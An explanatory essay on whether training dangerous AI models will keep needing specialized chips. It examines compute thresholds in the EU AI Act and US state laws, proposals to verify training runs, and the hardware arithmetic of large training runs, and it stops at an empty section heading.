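# Will training dangerous AI models keep requiring specialized hardware?

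## The assumption and the thresholds that rest on it

Governments that want to oversee the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before they are finished. Most commonly, a rule covers a model if training it took more than a set number of calculations. Training on that scale has so far required thousands of specialized chips. These chips are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain, and sit in large buildings, so a government can hope to find them even if their owner doesn't disclose them. This approach assumes that any model capable of great harm takes that many calculations, and that much specialized hardware, to train.

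An AI model of the kind at issue is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The parameters start out more or less random. During training, computers run examples through the model, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and shift the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this thousands or millions of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to, roughly, the number of times the beads move on an abacus. After training, anyone who has the parameters can run the model, which is called inference. Inference also takes compute, but the thresholds discussed here count training compute.

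The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10^25 is a 1 with 25 zeros. If one chip performed 10^15 operations per second, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take it 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years. A thousand such chips working together would finish in about four months, which is why large training runs need so many chips at once.

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centers, with large, fast memory and fast links to other chips. A consumer GPU is a graphics card for a personal computer. It can do the same arithmetic, but it has less memory and much slower links to other cards.

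### Shavit's question and his answers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that governments could use to check compliance with agreed rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in their memory, developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would test a sample of snapshots against the records. Chip-producing countries would track sales so that no one could secretly build up a large stock. The system covers only AI chips, not personal computers.

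Such a system is worth building only if dangerous models come from large training runs on AI chips. Shavit acknowledged this and devoted a two-part appendix to it.

He first asked whether the most capable models will keep needing large-scale training. He reported "intense disagreement" among researchers and did not claim to settle it. He argued that they might, because many recent breakthroughs had come from larger models or more training data, both of which require more compute, and some abilities, such as reasoning through a problem in written steps, had seemed to appear only in the largest models. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the view that general methods that exploit more computation eventually outperform the alternatives. He also noted that leading companies were spending more and more on compute, which suggests that insiders expected the best models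 to keep requiring it. But he granted that a developer can often reach any one narrow capability on a much smaller budget, and that better algorithms and faster chips will keep reducing the number of chips needed for a specific capability. He therefore proposed gradually tightening enforcement to cover smaller quantities of chips.

Investment by AI companies is good evidence of what it takes to have the best model on the market, but poor evidence of what it will later cost to train a model with the same abilities, since no company pays for a record-breaking training run to get last year's abilities. The observation about reasoning in steps came from the models and methods of 2022, so it could not establish how large a model would need to be under later methods.

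The other half of the appendix concerns the chips. Shavit wrote that nearly all large training runs used data center hardware, mainly because it has faster links, but also because it uses less energy for the same work and because licence terms often bar consumer cards from data centers. But research from 2022 had suggested that large-scale training on consumer chips might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. If this became practical for bad actors, he thought, regulators might need a different method of detection. They could look for data centers themselves, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for undeclared nuclear facilities, regulate the high-capacity switches that connect many chips, or fit consumer chips with monitoring hardware. Splitting a run among several data centers would not by itself defeat his scheme, as long as each of them used AI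 chips.

Shavit admitted further limits. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation by 2023, many without the security features his design requires, and governments might be unable to locate them all. Because of these chips and ordinary ones, inspectors could reliably catch only training runs above a certain size. Smaller runs can also produce harmful models; his example was a vision system for a terrorist's drone. And people can copy a finished model and run it on consumer hardware. Shavit declined to extend enforcement to consumer hardware because it would mean policing what citizens do on their own computers, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". His framework therefore has no stricter version to use if dangerous training ever moves onto home computers.

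In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) asked whether the inspection methods of nuclear treaties could work for AI, and narrowed the question in nearly the same way. He considered only the training of models on "industrial-scale, specialized computer chips", because chips are easier to track than algorithms or data. Within that scope he was cautiously optimistic, but he added two qualifications in footnotes. His cost estimates hold only if ordinary commercial chips offer no way around the rules, and regulators would ideally keep updating any compute threshold so that it still covers high-risk development as algorithms improve.

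Baker's nuclear history also shows the risk of relying on assumptions of this type. Under the standard inspection agreements of the 1970s and 1980s, the IAEA watched declared nuclear sites and had little power to look for secret ones. Experts have offered several explanations for this gap, though Baker notes that the evidence is usually thin. One is that negotiators thought a self-contained nuclear fuel cycle would be too hard for most countries to build. Baker judges that this was true at the time but not for long. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had come close to a bomb through a secret program housed next door to buildings that inspectors were visiting. States then agreed on stronger inspection powers, which dozens of countries adopted. The comparison with AI is loose, since uranium processing did not get cheaper every year the way training does. If anything, that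 difference makes it riskier to rely on a fixed technical barrier for AI.

### Four claims in one

The assumption is easier to test once it is in pieces. It contains four separate claims:

1. A dangerous model takes a very large amount of training compute.
2. That compute has to come from AI chips.
3. The work occupies many chips for weeks or months.
4. All of this will stay true for years.

People tend to accept or reject these as a package, though evidence against one of them often leaves the rest standing.

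Training could stop requiring AI chips even if it still takes as much compute as before and many machines running for months. If researchers learn to train large models well over slow links, a developer could connect tens of thousands of gaming cards and run them for half a year. A register of AI chips would include none of those cards.

Faster chips can remove the need for many chips even if the other claims remain true. In the earlier example, a thousand chips took four months to complete 10^25 FLOP. Ten AI chips, each a hundred times as fast, would take the same four months. Training would still use the same amount of compute, all on specialized hardware, but the hardware would fit in a single room and its electricity use would no longer stand out.

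The claim about total compute is harder to refute on its own. Total compute equals the number of chips, times their working speed, times the length of the run, so when the total shrinks, the number of chips or the time normally shrinks too. A model that is dangerous at one narrow task and takes little compute to train would therefore also refute the claim about many chips. An unusual exception would be a large model that needs the memory of many AI chips just to hold its parameters but learns from slow laboratory experiments, so that the chips sit mostly idle for months. A rule that counted operations might not cover this project, even though an inspector who counted chips would notice it.

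Durability can fail even if the rest of the assumption is true today. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen by about a factor of three per year. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. If that decline continues, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train now would need 10^24 in about two years and 10^22 in a little over six. Ordinary progress would then make a law outdated even if it was accurate when written.

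### The best model of the year and the model that is dangerous

The whole question turns on a distinction between two statements that sound alike:

- The best model of each year takes vast compute.
- A model with this particular dangerous ability takes vast compute.

The first statement is about frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date. A model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones appear. Here, a dangerous model is one that can cause or substantially help cause large-scale harm, however it compares with other models. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it can still do so four years later, when a hundred other models are more capable.

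Shavit's paper describes the models he wants to catch as "the most advanced (and thus most dangerous)", which treats a model's rank among its contemporaries as a measure of how dangerous it is. That inference is reasonable at any one time but fails over several years, because last year's most dangerous model keeps all its abilities after newer models overtake it.

Some round numbers show how far the two statements can drift apart. Say that the first model with a certain dangerous ability appears today and takes 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms and better data then cut the compute for that same ability by a factor *g* every year, which is the yearly efficiency gain. After *t* years the requirement is

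$$R(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{g^{\,t}}.$$

With *g* = 3, the figure Scher and colleagues use, the requirement falls below 10^25 FLOP after a little more than two years and below 10^24 after a little more than four. If the largest training runs meanwhile triple in size each year, then after four years the best model takes about 8 × 10^27 FLOP to train, and the dangerous ability takes about 1.2 × 10^24. The leading companies would be using more hardware than ever, even though the compute needed for the dangerous ability had fallen by a factor of about eighty.

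The factor of three is an average over past progress, and the compute needed for a particular ability could fall faster or slower than that. Scher and colleagues note that progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself.

There is still a case for watching the frontier. Shavit argues that new abilities are most likely to appear in the largest training runs, and that society most needs time to adapt to those abilities. On this view, a threshold that catches only the leading models still provides a warning. By the time an ability is cheap to develop, defenders may have patched the software or stockpiled the vaccine, so the same ability would pose less danger. How reassuring this is depends on whether defences catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that for at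 least one technology they will not, and give biological weapons as a possible example. For harms like that, early warning is no substitute for keeping the ability out of reach, so it is the second statement that has to hold.

If the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors can violate an international AI agreement and the agreement becomes harder to enforce, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes in its comparison of eight proposals for such agreements.

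### Thresholds in force and proposed

A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The European Union has the lowest one now in force. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then address risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. As Third Way explains, the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, case by case, based on their capabilities.

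Enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Amendments postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI systems to late 2027 and 2028. The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 10^25 figure dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

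Three American states have set a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and a similar law in Illinois follow on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that New York and California both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and the threshold for a "large" developer, which has more duties, at yearly revenue above $500 million. The final New York text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. New York has already opened registration for large developers, and in November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce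 the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

No comparable federal threshold exists. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A later order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left any compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

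The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose goes much further than any of these laws. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For post-training, the further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

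| Rule | Training threshold (total FLOP) | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; duty to address risks of large-scale harm | In force; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency disclosures, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and registration | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
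| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Disclosure duties on California's model, with audits from 2028 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Treaty proposal of Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | Approval and monitoring above the lower line; prohibition above the upper | Proposal; no government has adopted it |

The American threshold is ten thousand times higher than the treaty's lower one, partly because the state laws require paperwork from companies, while the treaty would stop them from training. Scher and colleagues also set their limits low because, they say, nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities begin. Their ban would start below the training compute of models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, which they put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24.

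The rules also depend on different parts of the assumption. The European and American laws rely on known companies to report themselves, so they depend on dangerous models taking a lot of compute, but hardly on the type or number of chips. A treaty between countries that distrust each other has to find hidden training runs, so it depends on dangerous models requiring AI chips, and thousands of them.

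New York's statute defines catastrophic risk by harm but uses compute to determine which models it covers. Catastrophic risk means a contribution to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, through such routes as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The threshold for coverage is 10^26 operations, so a model that reached the same abilities with a tenth of that compute would fall outside the act. An earlier version partly addressed this gap with a clause that is not in the final text. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), that version also covered models a developer had made by distillation, which is training a smaller model on a frontier model's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

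A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary for their time. The same law can therefore cover a growing number of ordinary models even as a given dangerous ability comes to require less compute than the threshold.

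Scher and colleagues doubt that the assumption will hold without intervention. They reason that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the smallest group of chips that inspectors must monitor will shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers can train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty therefore restricts research into better training algorithms as well as training itself. The need for specialized hardware would then persist partly because the law banned research that could remove it.

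## What a large training run demands of its hardware

Training a large model involves doing arithmetic, storing the model, and moving data between the chips that share it. A gaming card can also do the arithmetic, but more slowly. The case for specialized hardware rests mostly on storage and data movement.

### One training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the chips process one batch of text, which was about 4 million tokens for models such as GPT-3 and Falcon-180B.

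A step starts with the forward pass. The chips multiply the batch by the parameters of the model's first layer, feed the result into the second layer, and so on to the last, which produces a prediction of each next token. The chips then compare the predictions with the real text to calculate the error. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and compute a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter shifted slightly. Different chips have usually processed different parts of the batch, so they exchange their gradients and add them up. A formula called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update every parameter.

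Each training step needs the parameters updated by the previous step, so it can't begin until that step ends. Within a step, each layer has to wait for the one before it. Extra chips can share the work within a batch or a layer, but they can't remove this waiting.

The arithmetic is easy to count. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two such calculations, one for the parameter's own gradient and one to carry the error back to the previous layer, which adds 4. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use the same count, which leaves out some smaller operations. Training compute is therefore roughly

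$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For those, *N* counts only the active ones.

DeepMind's work on Chinchilla found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the formula gives *C* ≈ 120*N*². By that rule, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. Many developers now use more tokens per parameter, but we can use this model as an example.

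### Chips and days

An H100, the AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one sustains 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The example run then takes

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}} = 1.25\times10^{12}\ \text{seconds} \approx 14.5\ \text{million chip-days}.$$

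That is 145,000 chips for 100 days, or half as many for 200 days. A thousand chips would need about 40 years.

Nobody trains a model for 40 years, and the reason isn't only impatience. The research group Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months waste effort, because better methods and better chips keep arriving. A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose a run has to end on a certain date and lasts *T* years. The longer it lasts, the more work the chips do, but the older the methods and chips it started with. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, and chips get 1.35 times as much done per dollar each year, then the value of the run is proportional to

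$$T \times (3 \times 1.35)^{-T}.$$

This is largest at *T* = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's median is also 8.6 months, with a 90% range from 6.1 to 14.2. Training times for frontier models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and would reach the limit around 2027 if that trend continues. After that, growth has to come from more chips or faster ones.

A developer with a small, fixed stock of chips faces nearly the same limit. Without the gain from newer hardware, the formula gives about 11 months. If the chips would need longer than that to reach a certain ability, the developer would finish sooner by waiting for better methods and starting later. So a developer can't make up for having few chips by running them for decades, though better methods can let the same chips achieve more over time.

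Faster chips reduce the number needed. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of peak, the example run needs about 36,000 of them for 100 days. Rubin is more than four times as fast on 8-bit numbers. A developer who could do the whole run in 8 bits at the same 40% of peak, which may be optimistic, would need about 8,300 chips.

The GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card, the top consumer GPU of its generation, peaks at about 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, according to NVIDIA's description of the design. At 40% of that, the same run would take 69 million card-days, or about 690,000 cards for 100 days. Each card can draw 575 watts, so the cards alone would use around 400 megawatts. By comparison, the whole site for the 36,000 Rubins would need about 90 megawatts, based on NVIDIA's plans for a 100-megawatt facility.

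By the same calculation, about 1,400 gaming cards would take 100 days to do a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would start its ban. The cards' slow arithmetic would make them a very expensive way to match the largest runs, but it would not be much of an obstacle at 10^24 FLOP. If gaming cards are unsuitable for runs of that size too, the reason must be their memory or the links between them.

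### Memory

During training, a chip has to store much more than the parameters. With the common optimizer Adam and 16-bit arithmetic, each parameter requires about 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. The intermediate results of the forward pass take up additional memory.

Training a model with 2 trillion parameters therefore takes at least 32 terabytes of memory. That would fill about 400 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, 110 Rubins with 288 gigabytes each, or 1,000 RTX 5090s with 32 gigabytes each. A single 5090 has room to train a model with about 2 billion parameters, and a computer with eight of them has room for about 16 billion.

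Mixtures of experts need more memory relative to arithmetic, because the chips have to store every parameter even though each token uses only some of them. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum essay from 2026, Nesov estimates that the largest models of that year have about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active for any one token. At 16 bytes per parameter, a single copy would take 160 terabytes, or the memory of 5,000 gaming cards. The parameter counts are an outsider's estimate, not a developer's figures. Whatever the exact numbers, a technique that saves arithmetic can leave the need for memory unchanged or raise it.

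### Dividing the work

Since no chip can hold such a model or finish the work alone, developers divide the run in several ways at once.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups exchange gradients once per step. Each exchange is large, because every group has to receive about two numbers for each parameter in the model, but the exchanges are infrequent, so data parallelism is the natural way to spread a run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google used it to split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Other methods can cut the traffic between sites much further.

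Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips, so each chip does only part of each multiplication and the chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications. A model can have a hundred layers, each with several multiplications, and the chips go through all of them forwards and backwards in every training step. This communication is the heaviest load on the interconnect, so developers confine it to their fastest links.

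Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. A chip passes on only the output of its last layer, so there is little traffic. The difficulty is idle time, since the last chip has nothing to do until the first results reach it. Developers cut the batch into small portions to keep the line full. With *p* stages and *m* portions, the idle share in a simple schedule is

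$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}.$$

Eight stages with eight portions leave the chips idle 47% of the time; with 32 portions it is 18%. Cleverer schedules can remove the idle time almost entirely. But smaller portions have a price of their own, because a chip has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each one. (Mixtures of experts allow a fourth method, expert parallelism, in which each chip holds some of the experts and tokens travel to the chips they need.)

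Falcon-180B's training combined these methods on 4,096 chips. It used 64 copies of the model, each divided into 8 pipeline stages, with every stage split among 8 chips. Formulas from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that each chip had to receive roughly 56 gigabytes of data per step for tensor parallelism, 11 for data parallelism, and a third of a gigabyte for the pipeline.

### How far behind gaming cards are

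In Shavit's comparison, the H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, while the RTX 4090 gaming card can exchange 64 GB/s. Rubin, a successor to the H100, has a 3,000 GB/s link. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* confirms that the RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, doesn't support NVLink, the company's fast connection between chips. The RTX 5090 has only the standard slot that connects a card to its own computer, and the latest version of that slot carries about 128 GB/s.

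| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (10^15 FLOP per second) | Memory (GB) | Fastest link (GB/s) | Chips for the example run in 100 days | Chips to hold one copy of the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 900 | 145,000 | 400 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 288 | 3,000 | 36,000 | 110 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.17 | 24 | 64 | 880,000 | 1,300 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.21 | 32 | 128 | 690,000 | 1,000 |

Shavit's figures put the H100's link at 14 times the speed of the 4090's. Rubin's link is 23 times as fast as the 5090's. The gaming cards are at less of a disadvantage than these ratios suggest, because a slower chip processes less data per second and can stay busy with a slower link. The 4090 is about six times slower than the H100 at arithmetic, so its link is a little over two times slower per operation. For the 5090 and Rubin, link speed per operation is almost equal.

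The 5090's more serious handicap is that it can exchange data at 128 GB/s only with cards in the same computer, which holds a handful at most. Data for any other card goes over an ordinary network. The 72 Rubins in a rack can all exchange data at full speed, and together they have over 20 terabytes of memory. Each also gets 450 GB/s of network capacity outside the rack, more than three times what a 5090 has inside its own computer.

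Gaming cards are slower and have less memory than AI chips, so a run needs many more of them, and splitting a model into more pieces means moving more data. This matters little for a model that fits in one computer, but for one that fills a thousand cards in more than a hundred computers, tensor parallelism would have to run over connections far too slow for it. The advantage of AI chips therefore grows with the size of the model, and it is smallest for the models that a hidden or poorly funded project would be most likely to train.

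### The limit at 2 × 10^28 FLOP

Data movement becomes a problem even for the best AI chips if a training run is large enough. By the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times the compute trains a model ten times the size. If the run still has to finish in three months, it needs 100 times as many chips. But the work in each training step grows only with the size of the model and the batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch can roughly double, so with a model ten times larger, each step contains about 20 times as much work. Spread over 100 times as many chips, that leaves each chip with about a fifth as much work per step.

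Small portions of work are inefficient. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers in and out of memory. If *d* halves, the arithmetic falls eightfold but the data movement falls only fourfold. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers needs matrices with about 900 rows to keep its arithmetic units busy. With fewer rows, the units sit idle until data arrives from memory. Similar trade-offs apply to the links between chips.

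Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the best way to divide a training run of a given size among chips. They defined the limit on run size as the point where chips drop below 80% of the speed that one chip can sustain alone. For three-month runs on H100s, they put this limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The older A100 has a higher limit, 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its memory and links.

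Beyond this limit, training is still possible but increasingly wasteful. Latency, the minimum delay in sending even a tiny amount of data, sets a harder limit. If each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds including communication, and a model has 120 layers with two multiplications each in both the forward and backward passes, then a step takes at least about 4 milliseconds. The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has about ten million steps, so finishing in 100 days allows 0.84 seconds per step, 200 times the minimum. Larger models need more steps in the same time, so the margin shrinks. It disappears at about 400 trillion parameters and 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding chips doesn't help. A broader review, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, puts this limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

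These figures are theoretical, and small changes in the assumptions can change them a lot. A larger batch lets more chips work at once, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra tokens add little to each step. The most important assumption is how fast this size grows as models get larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows slowly. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found faster growth, which according to Epoch AI would raise the point where efficiency falls from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

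Later research hasn't settled the matter. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the theory behind the critical batch size no longer fits how developers train models, and proposes a different relation between the number of steps and the amount of data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a new formula to a large set of training runs, treating steps and batch size separately, and finds that the formula agrees with earlier measurements of the critical batch size.

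The hardware has also changed. Larger groups of connected chips have raised the limit, while arithmetic speed has again grown faster than link speed, which lowers it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the limit would rise to 4 × 10^29 if any number of H100s could communicate at NVLink speed. At the time, NVLink typically joined eight chips. It joined 72 in the Blackwell Ultra systems that NVIDIA (2025) presented, at 1,800 GB/s per chip, and Rubin also joins 72, with faster links. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about fourfold and link speed 3.3-fold, and the gap is much wider for 8-bit arithmetic.

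In 2024, when the largest known run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI expected developers to reach the limit in around three years. Nesov puts the largest runs of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and expects 2 × 10^28 in 2028, so runs aren't yet large enough for the limit to constrain them. Cost may constrain them first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

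This is an upper limit on the size of the largest training runs, two thousand times the EU's threshold, not the minimum needed for any dangerous ability.

### What counts as specialized

Shavit distinguishes AI chips from consumer GPUs by their links to other chips, and American export law once did something similar. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with links of at least 600 GB/s. NVIDIA then made a version of its A100 with slower links for the Chinese market. A year later, the Commerce Department published a new definition that left out link speed in the Federal Register (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

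The main criterion since then has been total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rule controls any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower data center chips that have high performance for their area. TPP is still in use. In August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, anyone applying to export "Artificial Intelligence commodities" had to state the total TPP of the shipment.

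This test does not cleanly separate AI chips from gaming cards. Based on the speeds NVIDIA lists for 8-bit numbers, the RTX 3090 of 2020 scores about 2,300. Its successor, the 4090, scores about 5,300 and the 5090 about 6,700, so both are over the threshold. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 D Full Specs* lists a speed for the 5090 D, a cut-down version of the 5090, that gives a score of 4,750. Rubin scores about 140,000.

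So the best gaming cards are AI chips under the export rules and consumer GPUs under Shavit's definition. If a monitoring system uses a fixed limit on arithmetic speed, it will cover more and more home computers as cards improve. A limit on link speed excludes those computers, but it also excludes any chip whose maker has slowed its links, as happened with the A100.

The export rules also cover only what American law can reach. China has a second source of AI chips in Huawei, whose Ascend series can handle large runs. In 2025, Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. By the 6*ND* rule, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. Ascend chips are as specialized as NVIDIA's, so they don't weaken the claim that large-scale training needs AI chips. But no one can count the world's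 AI chips from the sales records of American companies, so a treaty that relied on counting them would need China's cooperation.

Chen and colleagues at Rice University posed a more direct challenge in 2019, when they proposed training on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, instead of AI chips. For any given input, most units in a neural network contribute little or nothing. Their system, SLIDE, used a fast lookup method called hashing to guess which units would matter, and computed only those. This replaces a few huge multiplications with many small, irregular tasks, which CPUs handle better than AI chips do. On a task with 670,000 product categories, SLIDE on a 44-core CPU trained 3.5 times as fast as an ordinary program on a V100, an AI chip from 2017. Later work with Intel raised the advantage to as much as sevenfold.

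The test suited the method, because a network that has to choose among 670,000 categories spends most of its computation on units that turn out not to matter. The CPU system was also no cheaper than the AI chip. Some of the researchers founded a company, ThirdAI, which announced a CPU-trained model with 1.6 billion parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the example model above. No leading developer is known to have adopted the approach. Skipping most of the network did become common, but in the form of mixtures of experts, which skip large blocks instead of single units. The remaining work consists of big matrix multiplications, which run best on AI chips.

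Other designs depart further from today's chips. Photonic chips compute with light, analog chips with continuous voltages or currents, and neuromorphic chips with circuits modelled on nerve cells. Researchers have run trained models on such chips and trained small networks on some of them, but no one is publicly known to have trained a large language model on any. Training is harder for them than inference because it depends on adding up very small changes to the parameters, which noise in an analog signal can easily drown out. If one of these designs succeeded, it would still be specialized hardware, but inspectors would have to track a new kind of chip and a new set of factories.

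## Why the largest training runs have kept growing

Today's AI chips could handle training runs at least ten times larger than any known. Developers have a reason to attempt them because models have improved fairly predictably as training compute has grown. As long as that continues, whoever wants the best model needs about as much hardware as the richest competitor. This is the strongest argument that frontier models will keep requiring thousands of AI chips.

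### What more compute buys

Developers track a language model's training by its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. If they train models of many sizes with the same methods, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 models in its work on Chinchilla. With a later correction to that fit, and 20 tokens per parameter, the loss after a run of *C* FLOP is roughly

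$$L(C) \approx 1.82 + 0.14\left(\frac{10^{24}}{C}\right)^{0.18}.$$

The 1.82 is the loss that would remain however large the run, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the avoidable part. To halve it, a developer needs 2^(1/0.18) times as much compute, or about 47 times. (DeepMind's original fit makes it about 90 times.)

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. The training run used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so each dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP.

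| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Cost at Grok 4's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 1.96 | $1 million |
| 4.7 × 10^25 | 0.07 | 1.89 | $47 million |
| 2.2 × 10^27 | 0.035 | 1.86 | $2.2 billion |
| 10^29 | 0.018 | 1.84 | $100 billion |

The small drop in loss from the first row to the third raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from about 14% to 16%. The smaller model already handles the easy words, so the gain presumably comes mostly from rare and difficult ones, such as those in the next step of a proof.

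The curve is also a long extrapolation, since DeepMind's 400 models had at most 16 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay by tmychow, provides a check nearer the top of the range. It relates compute to test scores using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which had from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were all trained with similar methods. The essay then extrapolates to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, on general text. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the predicted line.

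A scaling law assumes that training methods stay the same. Better algorithms let a developer reach any given loss with less compute, but this doesn't necessarily reduce leading developers' demand for hardware. If a company with 100,000 chips finds a method that cuts the necessary compute to a third, it can train a model that would previously have taken 300,000 chips, and its competitors will expect it to do so.

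### The largest runs so far

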